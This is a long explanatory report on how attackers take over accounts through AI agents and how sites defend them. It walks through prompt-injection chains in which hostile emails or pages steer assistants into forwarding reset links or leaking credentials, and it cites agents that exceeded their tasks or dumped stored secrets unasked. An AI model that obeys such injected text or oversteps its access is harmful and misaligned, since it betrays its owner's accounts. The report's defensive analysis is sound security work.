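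In the Gemini, Hugging Face and Claude incidents, the agents relied on guessed passwords, credentials they came across and software flaws. None of the detailed reports describes an agent using rich personal data about an individual to get into an account. Some agents did reach personal data. Opus 4.7 copied users' chat histories, and the early version of Opus 4.6 read one person's private information after it was already inside.

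## Assistants that already hold access to a user's accounts

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a personal assistant usually doesn't have to find a way into its owner's accounts, because the owner has already given it access. She may have given it an access token for her mailbox, permission to open her password store, or control of a browser in which she is logged in. An attacker then only has to steer the assistant or take over the channel through which she gives it orders.

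MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, and warned that the most dangerous attacks may exploit the trust and autonomy that owners give such agents, not only bugs in the code. Many people may already be exposed. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a survey by the security company Menlo in which 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 per cent to financial accounts. The survey is weak evidence, since Menlo sells protection and the result depends on whom it asked.

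### From a hostile message to a second account

Suppose a woman lets an assistant read and send her email, and she has an account at an online shop that resets forgotten passwords by email. An attacker sends her a fake delivery notice that includes instructions for the assistant to forward the shop's password reset link to him. He then asks the shop to reset her password, and the shop emails her a reset link. When she asks the assistant to summarize her new mail, it reads the notice, treats the instructions as hers and forwards the link to the attacker. He sets a new password and takes over the shop account without logging in to her email.

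Let X stand for access to the shop account, I for the assistant following the attacker's text, R for its permission to read the reset email, and O for its ability to send the link out or open it. Then

X ⇐ I ∧ R ∧ O.

The attack fails if any of the three is missing. It also fails if the shop requires a second factor, but mailbox access was enough at most of the major websites that Wang, Arora and Reiter tested.

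Researchers have demonstrated most of these steps. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions in a web page to test Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet could fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, the security company Radware found that an incoming email could steer ChatGPT when it was connected to a Gmail account. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025.

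Attackers are trying this too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails containing hidden text aimed at the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Forever Security describes a file on a customer's computer that contained instructions for coding agents to send out session tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. Both accounts come from security vendors, and neither describes a criminal completing the whole attack.

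However, criminals have taken over accounts through a service's own assistant. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that in May 2026 attackers asked Meta's support assistant to change the email address on other people's accounts. The assistant sent a confirmation code and then a reset link to the new address, which bypassed two-factor login. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on 29 May, the day the wave of high-profile takeovers began.

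Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. The attackers in the Meta case could simply ask, because the assistant served anyone who contacted it. A personal assistant should obey only its owner, so an attacker has to make it mistake his text for the owner's.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

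A language model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it chooses each next token from

P(next token | rules, request, email).

A developer can add labels that mark where the email begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model more likely to respect them, but can't guarantee that nothing inside the email will affect what the model does next. Database programs had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending the command and the visitor's input separately. Language models have no such clean separation, according to The Decoder.

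Ignoring every instruction in a page or message would make the assistant much less useful. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, and an owner may want the assistant to do what a colleague asks in an email. Coding agents follow certain instruction files by design, so Forever Security says the agents' makers have no bug to patch. The model therefore has to judge who wrote the text and whether the owner would want it followed.

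Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from obeying it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on pages that contained injected instructions. They asked each model in one test whether the page contained an attack, and in another gave it an ordinary task on the same page. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the other test.

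### Okta's test of OpenClaw

An attacker who controls the channel that carries the owner's orders doesn't need to disguise malicious ones. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this for Okta, a company that sells login and identity software. In their scenario, the owner had given OpenClaw, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords and keys. The owner sent orders through the messaging service Telegram, and an attacker had taken over that account.

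The attacker asked the agent for an access credential but told it not to put the credential in the chat, since that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and displayed it in a window on the computer's desktop instead. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased its record of these steps, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent one that showed the credential.

The model's caution failed because it judged each request without considering the one before it. Displaying a credential on the owner's own screen is fairly harmless, and so is sending a screenshot that shows nothing secret, but doing one after the other sends out the credential. Better judgement by the model would help, but the more serious weakness is that anyone with access to the Telegram account could give orders, so everything in the Keychain was in effect only as secure as the Telegram login.

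This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate, and it assumed the attacker had already hijacked the Telegram account. Kirk said in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* that tricking an agent takes a "long and slow" approach. But in another of Okta's tests, an agent supplied a credential for a test Gmail account as soon as the tester asked, then warned that the credential should be revoked.

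### Credentials exposed with no attacker

Kirk and Daly also asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on the mock website of a pie business. The agent put all its stored credentials, including passwords and access keys, into the email field, though nobody had asked for them. It ran on a small model whose makers had deliberately left out the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream assistants.

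TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a more ordinary case. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a settings file that also held passwords for live systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells network security, and mentions no misuse of the passwords. Unlike the agents that broke into systems outside their tasks, this assistant had permission to read the file. The mistake was storing passwords it didn't need in the same file as the token.

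### How often attackers hijack browser agents

Researchers measure the success of these attacks by the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The table compares this share with and without defences, using results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic report from late 2025, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), and *WARD* (2026), which introduces a detector for attacks on web agents.

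| Source and model | No defence | Defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WARD*, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 77.0% | Warning in the agent's instructions | 75.0% |
| *WARD*, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 77.0% | Second model as a guard | 23.9% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | Filters on incoming text and outgoing actions | 0.08% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | Filters on incoming text and outgoing actions | 0% |
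| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.3% | Average of 11 defences, with attacks adapted to each | 92.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so Opus 4.8 may not be easier to hijack than Opus 4.5. Comparisons within a row are more informative. Warning an agent about hostile text hardly helped, but a separate guard stopped most attacks. With that guard, attacks placed in email pages still succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time.

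Anthropic's filters work at two points. One inspects what the agent reads, and the other can block a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. If the two fail independently and each misses one attack in 20, the success rate against Opus 4.8 falls to

31.5% × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.08%,

which matches the measured rate. That doesn't prove the filters fail independently, but it shows how two imperfect filters could produce such a low number.

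The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the Opus 5 result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic ran this test on its own product, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Even with no successes, an attacker might be able to break as many as 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. Small rates also matter when attacks are easy to repeat. At the 0.08 per cent measured for Opus 4.8, a criminal who sent one message to each of a million assistants would steer about 800 of them.

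Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result partly because their attacks contained nothing openly malicious. A pop-up might show a message that the user's session had expired, with a sign-in button whose address was visible only in the page's code. An automated attacker could use feedback from the defence to revise each pop-up over up to ten rounds. The 92 per cent figure does not measure how often a leading assistant would give away a real password, because the tested agent ran on a small open model and typing any text into the false sign-in page counted as success.

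The same researchers retrained one detector on their attack pages and reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, but the detector then raised false alarms on 76.7 per cent of harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent. The zero success rate also seems to apply only to the original pop-ups, since the researchers compare it with the detector's earlier score on those, not the revised ones.

Attacks found on real websites are much weaker. Chen and colleagues collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read and tried them unchanged on seven models. The injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. When a program could revise them over as many as 64 attempts, the rate rose to 30.66 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 95.41 per cent for Kimi K2, the least resistant. Account takeover usually requires the agent to do something, such as forward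 a message, rather than just give a false answer. For goals that involved changing something, the rates were 7.90 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 91.41 per cent for Kimi K2.

Attackers can rarely practise on a victim's own assistant, but they can practise on a copy of the same product. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent still succeeded within 200. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, 200 attempts would almost always produce a success. Some situations must therefore resist nearly every attempt while others give way quickly, and attackers can look for the weaker ones.

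### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Better models and filters make the assistant less likely to follow hostile text. Owners can also apply least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task needs, and only for as long as needed. Kirk and Daly explain that agents "can't expose secrets they were never given." In the shop example, least privilege removes R or O. An assistant that summarises mail could read messages but be unable to send anything or open links. Another could manage the calendar without seeing the mailbox.

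The drawback is that the owner has to send replies herself and move information between assistants. Permissions are also often too coarse, since access to the mailbox normally includes the reset links in it. People also work around inconvenient limits. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's official connection kept an assistant out of some internal documents, so an employee used a new access token to give it access another way.

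Short-lived tokens protect an assistant's access just as short-lived keys protect a company's programs. But when a token expires, the owner may have to authorise the assistant again, and unattended jobs can fail. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes an administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. To avoid such interruptions, many services issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the assistant can use to get new access tokens. If an attacker steals the refresh token, short expiry times offer little protection. They also don't stop a hijacked assistant from forwarding a reset link within seconds, while its access is still valid.

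A separate program can log the assistant in without showing the password to the model. When the model sends a login request, the program checks the site's address and enters the password, and the model receives only the logged-in page. The model therefore can't paste the password into a form, and the program won't enter it on a fake sign-in page because the address doesn't match. The owner has to set this up for each account, and some sites won't work with it. The assistant is still logged in afterwards, so an attacker who steers it can act in the account. The assistant may also be able to reach the session token. One of Okta's agents followed a suggestion to copy such tokens from one browser to another, but the attempt failed for technical reasons.

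Human approval can stop the last step of an attack. Barracuda recommends it for payments and changes to suppliers' bank details, and it makes as much sense for password resets and changes of recovery address. The request has to reach the owner by a route the assistant doesn't control. A confirmation email is useless if the assistant can read and answer it, and so is a question sent to a hijacked Telegram account. The approval screen should also show the actual recipient and amount, because the assistant's summary can be compromised. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden text that made an assistant list a false change of payment details as an urgent task.

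Each approval request interrupts the owner, and people stop reading requests that come too often. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever Security says that when coding tools ask whether to trust a project, "everyone just hits 'Trust'". An "always allow" setting removes both the interruption and the protection. In one Okta test, an earlier choice of this kind let the agent fetch a Wi-Fi password from the Keychain and pass it to an attacker. Owners are more likely to read requests if only a few serious actions need approval, but the assistant can then leak private mail without asking.

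Logs help only after something has happened, and if the assistant uses the owner's login, the mail provider can't tell which of them forwarded the reset link. Giving the assistant a separate identity lets the provider record who acted, and lets the owner cut off the assistant without locking herself out. 1Password, which sells password managers, is building a service that ties each credential it issues to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it. The company's survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff also illustrates the demand, though it is no better as evidence than Menlo's. In it, 47 per cent of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions buried in a page, message or tool output.

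Separate identities require support from every service the assistant uses, and somebody has to read the logs. A record that the assistant forwarded a link also doesn't show whether the request came from the owner or a hostile email. The log would also have to include what the assistant read beforehand, which creates another copy of the owner's private mail to protect.

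## Protecting the account

Most of the attacks described so far end at a login page, a recovery form or a session that is already open. A site can defend all three without knowing whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. But each defence stops only some of these attacks. A stronger password doesn't stop an attacker who has copied a session token, and a limit on guesses doesn't stop one who gets a new password from the help desk.

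### How a passkey login works

Passkeys close more of these routes than any other kind of login, because the owner and the site no longer share a secret. When she creates a passkey, her phone, computer or password manager generates two linked keys for that site. The private key can sign messages and stays with her. The site stores the public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Each later login then goes as follows:

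1. The site sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before. NIST requires at least 64 bits.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to and looks for a passkey made for that site.
3. The owner approves the login with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. Her device checks this itself and sends none of it to the site.
4. The device computes signature = Sign(private key, challenge, address).
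5. The site checks the signature with the public key and lets her in if the challenge and the address are its own.

Targeted guessing fails when an account uses a private key for login, because the key is random and nothing in the user's mail or photographs helps an attacker guess it. A thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in. Replaying a recorded login also fails, because the site sends a different challenge each time.

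The kind of relay page described earlier fails at the second step because the browser finds no passkey for the impostor's address. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard that browsers follow, requires both the browser and the program holding the key to limit each passkey to the site it was created for, so the protection doesn't depend on the owner noticing a misspelt address.

WebAuthn Level 3, the latest version of the standard, slightly relaxes the limit on where a passkey works. It became official in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. A company with several domains no longer needs a separate passkey for each, but an attacker who took over the least protected domain could presumably use it to request signatures from the shared passkey.

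Eurasia Review's *The World Is Going Passwordless* describes how physical security keys, which work on the same principle as passkeys, protected the internet company Cloudflare in July 2022. Three employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attacker tried the passwords on the real system but couldn't log in because Cloudflare also required a security key.

### What passkeys leave open

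Let K stand for the passkey, P for the password, S for a texted code and M for a reset that needs only the mailbox. A site that adds passkeys and removes nothing has the rule

X ⇐ K ∨ (P ∧ S) ∨ M.

An attacker can still use either of the old methods of signing in after the owner adds a safer one. The account becomes harder to break into only when the site or the owner turns the old methods off.

Passkeys also don't protect against a flaw in the login code, and they don't protect the access keys that programs use. A malicious program on the owner's computer can copy the session token after she logs in.

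Many passkeys synchronise between devices through a cloud account, so a user who loses a phone still has a copy. This makes the cloud account a target too. NIST accepts synchronised passkeys for most purposes but not at the highest of its three assurance levels, which requires the key to stay inside hardware that can't export it.

Most logins still don't use a passkey. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association that promotes passkeys, estimated in May that 5 billion were in use, and Eurasia Review reports that the alliance's October estimate was 7 billion. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* describes the alliance's own data from 15 large consumer services. Among the services that reported the figure, passkeys accounted for an average of 36 per cent of successful sign-ins, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The alliance named only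 nine companies in the earlier index, so some of the rise may come from a change in who took part.

Dashlane, which sells a password manager, reports lower figures for its own users. Passkeys made up 28 per cent of their logins at Google, 17 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at eBay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*.

Many employers also still rely on older sign-in methods. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. While 68 per cent said they were deploying, piloting or already using passkeys, 57 per cent said their employees mostly signed in with a password, either alone or with a code or phone prompt that a relay page can defeat.

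### Accounts that keep a password

Under NIST's current guideline, SP 800-63-4, sites must not require a mixture of character types or make users change passwords on a schedule, but they must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. Research on password guessing supports the rule against scheduled changes. People who have to change a password every few months tend to alter the old one slightly, and models such as KNNGuess learn those alterations.

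The guideline also requires sites to compare each new password with a list of common, expected and leaked ones and to refuse any match. This prevents the easiest attack in the earlier example of a site with a million users, where the attacker opened 471,000 accounts within 100 guesses each, 293,000 of them because their owners had reused an old password unchanged. If the site refused the leaked passwords and the affected users chose new ones as other users did, the attacker would open roughly 250,000 accounts. A limit of ten guesses per account would reduce that to just under 200,000.

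The estimate may be optimistic, because someone whose password has just been refused may add a digit to it. NIST's check compares whole passwords, so if nora1987 is on the list, nora1988 can still pass. When the user types the old and new passwords together, a site could catch many such changes by running a guessing model on the old password and refusing the new one if it is among the first 1,000 guesses. This would take about a second at KNNGuess's reported speed.

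Limiting login attempts protects passwords that the list misses. NIST requires sites to disable a password after 100 consecutive failed attempts, until the owner sets up a login again. However, anyone can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. NIST also advises sites to disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in, so if she logs in daily, an attacker could make up to 99 guesses a day without reaching the limit. Sites should therefore also count failures over a longer period.

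A password manager removes the advantage that personal data give. If it picks the password *w* at random, then for any information *x* about the owner,

P(w | x) = P(w).

A password manager can generate random passwords. PassLLM would do no better than chance at guessing them, even with all of the user's personal details. The manager also gives each site a different password, which prevents credential stuffing. NIST's rules require sites to allow password managers and recommend that they let people paste passwords. However, the manager keeps all the passwords in one place, where an infostealer may find them.

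Slow hashing matters only after someone has stolen the password database, and it protects less when the attacker has personal data about the users. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker who knows nothing about Nora might need nearly four hours to reach her password, nora1987, on the 14 millionth guess. If he knows her name and birth year, it is among his first 200 guesses, and he finds it within a fifth of a second. A hash slow enough to make up for that would make login slower than customers would tolerate. The separately stored secret key that NIST recommends does protect such a password.

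### Strength meters that know the user

Ordinary password strength meters check length and character variety, so they can give a high rating to a password made from the user's own surname and city. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (Atzori, Caruccio and colleagues, 2025) presents a meter that also takes public information into account. Starting with a name and a photograph, it finds the person's Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram profiles using face recognition and combines the information in them. A language model then assesses the password against that information.

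The test used data from 100 volunteers. When the best model, Claude 2.1, had only basic details about each person, 76 per cent of the passwords it rated as strong were strong. With the fuller profile, that share rose to 89 per cent, but the model's overall accuracy rose only from 75 to 77 per cent. The model probably became stricter in general, passing fewer weak passwords but also failing more strong ones.

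The test was also rather artificial, because a language model generated the strong passwords and a program that combines personal details generated the weak ones. Telling these apart may be easier for the meter than judging passwords that people choose. The models are several years old, so newer ones might do better.

A password-strength meter that checks passwords against personal data needs the same profile that an attacker would want. If the site sends the profile and the proposed password to an outside model, it creates a new record of both. Running the model on the user's device would avoid this. People willing to use a password manager can use a random password and don't need the meter.

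### Which second factor

A second factor protects an account even when an attacker has guessed or bought the password, but some kinds protect better than others. Thomas and Moscicki of Google measured the difference using real attempts to take over Google accounts in *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019). The table lists their results alongside NIST's current position on each method.

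| Second step | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked | NIST's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | Restricted |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | Not enough just to tap "approve" |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% | Resists phishing if bound to the site |

Any second factor stopped the programs that try leaked passwords in bulk. Some worked better than others when a person targeted a particular account, a kind of attack that language models make cheaper. The figures for text messages and prompts are probably too high for today, because ready-made relay kits have become common since 2019. Security keys may have done well partly because their users were presumably more careful than average, but the way the keys work gives a good reason to expect that result.

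"Restricted" means a service may text codes only if it also offers a safer method, warns users of the risk and has a plan for stopping. NIST also tells services to consider whether the phone number has recently moved to a new SIM card or network, since that can mean a thief has taken over the number. It forbids emailed codes as a second factor but allows them for recovery.

An attacker who has the password can keep sending login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner approves one to make them stop. NIST therefore requires the owner to copy a code between the login page and the phone, so the owner has to take part in a particular login to approve it. An attacker can still trick the owner into copying the code by using a fake page that relays the login to the real site.

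The recent evidence on passkeys comes mainly from companies that have adopted them. In the FIDO Alliance's index, all eight services that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after adopting passkeys, and three reported fewer account takeovers. Biometric Update does not report how large these declines were, and the companies may have improved other defences at the same time.

### Scoring a login

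Many sites also estimate how likely it is that a login is an attack, using the device, the place, the time and the way the person types. One way to combine such signals is to multiply odds:

odds of attack = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × …

Each r is a likelihood ratio, the share of attacks that show a signal divided by the share of genuine logins that show it. Suppose one login in 1,000 is an attack, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. An unfamiliar device appears in 90 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of genuine logins, a ratio of 18. An unfamiliar country appears in 50 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of genuine logins, a ratio of 50. A login with both signals has odds of 900 to 999 of being an attack, or a probability of about 47 per cent.

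Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent. They often aren't, and the score is then too high. For example, somebody who buys a new phone on holiday may log in from a new device and a new place at the same time.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Take 10 million logins, 10,000 of them attacks, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine logins. It catches 9,500 attacks and flags 99,900 genuine logins. The share of alarms that are real is

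9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 99,900) = 8.7 per cent.

Catching every attack would raise this only to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps far more.

| Genuine logins wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 90.5% |

A site with the first detector can't lock every flagged account, so it usually asks for another proof of identity. But in an experiment that Thomas and Moscicki describe, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. At that rate, the site would turn away about 38,000 genuine logins, at least temporarily, to stop 9,500 attacks. A passkey on the device the person is already using would let most of those genuine logins through.

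### Whether behavioural signals survive imitation

A signal helps only if attackers don't copy it. If the attacker in the example connects from the owner's country, the second signal disappears, and the calculated probability of an attack falls from 47 to 1.8 per cent. Someone who has read the owner's messages or location history knows which city to appear to connect from and when she is usually online.

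Typing rhythm is harder to copy from ordinary records, but typing checks make many mistakes even without imitation. Programs can also generate convincing timings, as described earlier. If imitated typing passes as often as genuine typing, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish the user from an imitator.

Behavioural signals are most useful against attackers who try thousands of accounts without imitating their owners. They offer much less protection to a person the attacker has studied. They may also become noisier as AI assistants log in for users, because a genuine login may then involve no human typing.

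An attacker can't reproduce a cryptographic key held in the owner's device, however much he knows about her, so he has to steal or control the device.

### Binding a session to a device

The same kind of key can protect the session after login. Normally, a stolen session token works on any computer. With session binding, the browser creates a key in the device's hardware when the session starts, and the site gives the browser only short-lived tokens. To get another token, the browser must use the key to sign a new challenge. A thief who copies a token can use it for a few minutes but can't renew it. Google has developed a version of session binding for Chrome called Device Bound Session Credentials.

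Binding a session to a device's hardware is a good defence against infostealers that copy tokens and send them elsewhere. A malicious program that stays on the computer can still request signatures from the hardware or act through the owner's browser. Binding also does little against relay phishing, because the attacker's machine starts the session and the site would bind the session to that machine. To stop both token theft and relay phishing, a site needs passkeys for the login and binding for the session that follows.

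Sites can also limit what someone can do with an open session. Eurasia Review argues that being signed in should not be enough to approve a large payment. The same reasoning applies to changing a recovery address or adding a new passkey. If the site requires a passkey signature for each of these actions, an attacker using a stolen token or a hijacked assistant can't complete them without the owner's approval, though the owner could still approve a fraudulent request without reading it.

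### Decoy passwords

Companies often take a long time to discover that a password database has been stolen. *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models* (Yu and Vargas Martin, 2022) cites an estimate of 287 days on average. Honeywords, which are false passwords stored beside each real one, are meant to shorten that delay. The site hashes all the passwords, and a separate system records which one is real. A thief who cracks the hashes might find 20 passwords for one account. If he tries to log in with a false one, the company is alerted that somebody has its database.

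If all *k* passwords look equally plausible, the chance that his first choice sets off the alarm is

1 − 1/k,

or 95 per cent for 20. But personal data can make the real one obvious. If only nora1987 contains the owner's name, a thief who knows the name will choose it and the alarm will stay silent. If five of the 20 contain her name and birth year in equally likely forms, the chance of catching him is 80 per cent. In effect, only the decoys that fit the person count.

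Yu and Vargas Martin asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to produce decoy passwords that keep the personal part of the real one. They then showed people the username and asked them to pick out the real password. Participants found this extremely difficult, but it was just as difficult with decoys from a simple program that swaps letters, digits and symbols. The pilot study therefore gives no evidence that GPT-3 is better, though the researchers suggest that a larger trial might favour it. The study also tested human judgement, whereas a serious thief would rank the candidates with a guessing model.

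Decoy passwords can cause false alarms. In one example, GPT-3 at its most predictable setting suggested decoys for the password toby2009bjs that ended in bjd, bjx and bjz. D, X and Z are all next to S on a standard keyboard, so the owner could set off the alarm by mistyping one letter. More varied decoys avoid this but may lose the personal part of the password. Decoys that suit the owner well are also the passwords an online attacker would guess, which could set off the alarm when nobody has stolen anything.

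The method sends each real password to an outside company's model, which is a serious risk to take in order to detect theft. A site could run a model on its own machines instead. The alarm also works only at the site that stores the decoys. Because many people reuse passwords, a thief can first try the candidates on other sites to find out which is real.

### Recovering an account without locking out its owner

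As logins become stronger, attackers have more reason to target account recovery. Security questions can no longer be justified, and NIST forbids sites to prompt users with them when they choose a password. If a text message alone is enough to reset a login, anyone who controls the phone number can take over the account. The best replacement is a second passkey on another device, because the user logs in with it as usual and the site doesn't have to relax its login rules. Someone who owns only one device can save recovery codes on paper, as long as they can still find them years later.

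Every recovery method helps the owner and may help an attacker. Suppose an account has three methods. The owner has a 10 per cent chance of having lost each one when she needs it, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining each one. All these chances are independent.

| Methods needed | Owner locked out | Attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
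| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two makes an attacker 100 times less likely to get in, but locks out 28 times as many owners. NIST's two-code rule is therefore reasonable for a valuable account but may be too strict for a forum login. Independence matters here too. If the owner keeps her passkey, recovery codes and open mailbox on one phone, she loses all three when she loses the phone, and a thief who can unlock it gets all three.

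A site can also delay account recovery for a few days, notify every registered device and address, and complete the recovery only if nobody objects. This gives the owner time to stop an impostor, unless the impostor controls the owner's mailbox and deletes the warning. But someone locked out of their email while travelling may need access that day.

Employers can check identity in ways that a consumer service can't. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 89 per cent of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access after a passkey was lost. Of these, 51 per cent relied on a secure process run by administrators, 41 per cent on employees registering more than one credential or device, and 40 per cent on a manager or colleague vouching for the person. These figures don't show how often recovery lets in the wrong person. Managers and colleagues are much harder to fool face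 to face than over the phone, where an attacker can imitate the employee's voice.

Temporary exceptions to security rules need an end date. In January 2024, attackers took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account after gaining control of the phone number attached to it. The commission said that X had switched off the account's second factor six months earlier, at the request of staff who were having trouble logging in. Nobody switched it back on after they regained access.

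## Limiting, monitoring and testing capable models

Passkeys and login limits protect an account whatever tools the attacker uses. A model's developer can act earlier by limiting who can use the model's strongest security skills, monitoring how customers use them, and testing what the model can do before releasing it.

### Who may use the strongest skills

An engineer testing her own company's login page may ask a model for a way past it in the same words a thief would use. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between the two people, so developers have begun to restrict some capabilities to vetted customers.

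When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it restricted the whole model to selected companies and open-source developers because it wanted defenders to secure important systems before similar models became widely available. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, puts the number of companies at 40, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. The model had found many flaws, including ways to bypass logins, and using it took little expertise. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

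OpenAI restricted part of a model. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

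- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

In tests led by security experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI still planned to release the model widely, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced security features. According to Fortune (2026), the testers are people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge how well it vets them. A volunteer who maintains the login software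 for a few hundred small websites might not qualify, even though their users need protection too.

Everyone else gets a version trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is

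1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59 per cent.

A model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one, so real attempts are not independent. But the calculation still shows why a developer can't rely on refusals alone. OpenAI adds separate filters and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

### A contractor's login

A few members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, on 21 April. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they guessed where Anthropic kept the model by using information about the company's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

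Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web reported the company had found no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group could still use the model when the story appeared.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. If N people have access and each has an independent probability p of sharing or losing it, then

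P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 3,000 people (N) and a one-in-1,000 chance for each (p), the probability is 95 per cent. A developer can lower N by admitting named individuals instead of whole companies. It can lower p by requiring passkeys and binding sessions to known devices, so that a borrowed password is not enough to get in.

Lindner also said that China must already have gained access to the model, but offered no evidence. The known leak reached a handful of hobbyists, which is far less dangerous than giving everyone access. The leak shows that restricted access needs the same protection as any other valuable account.

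### Open-weight models some months later

The main objection to restricted access is that its protection doesn't last, because other developers keep releasing better open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

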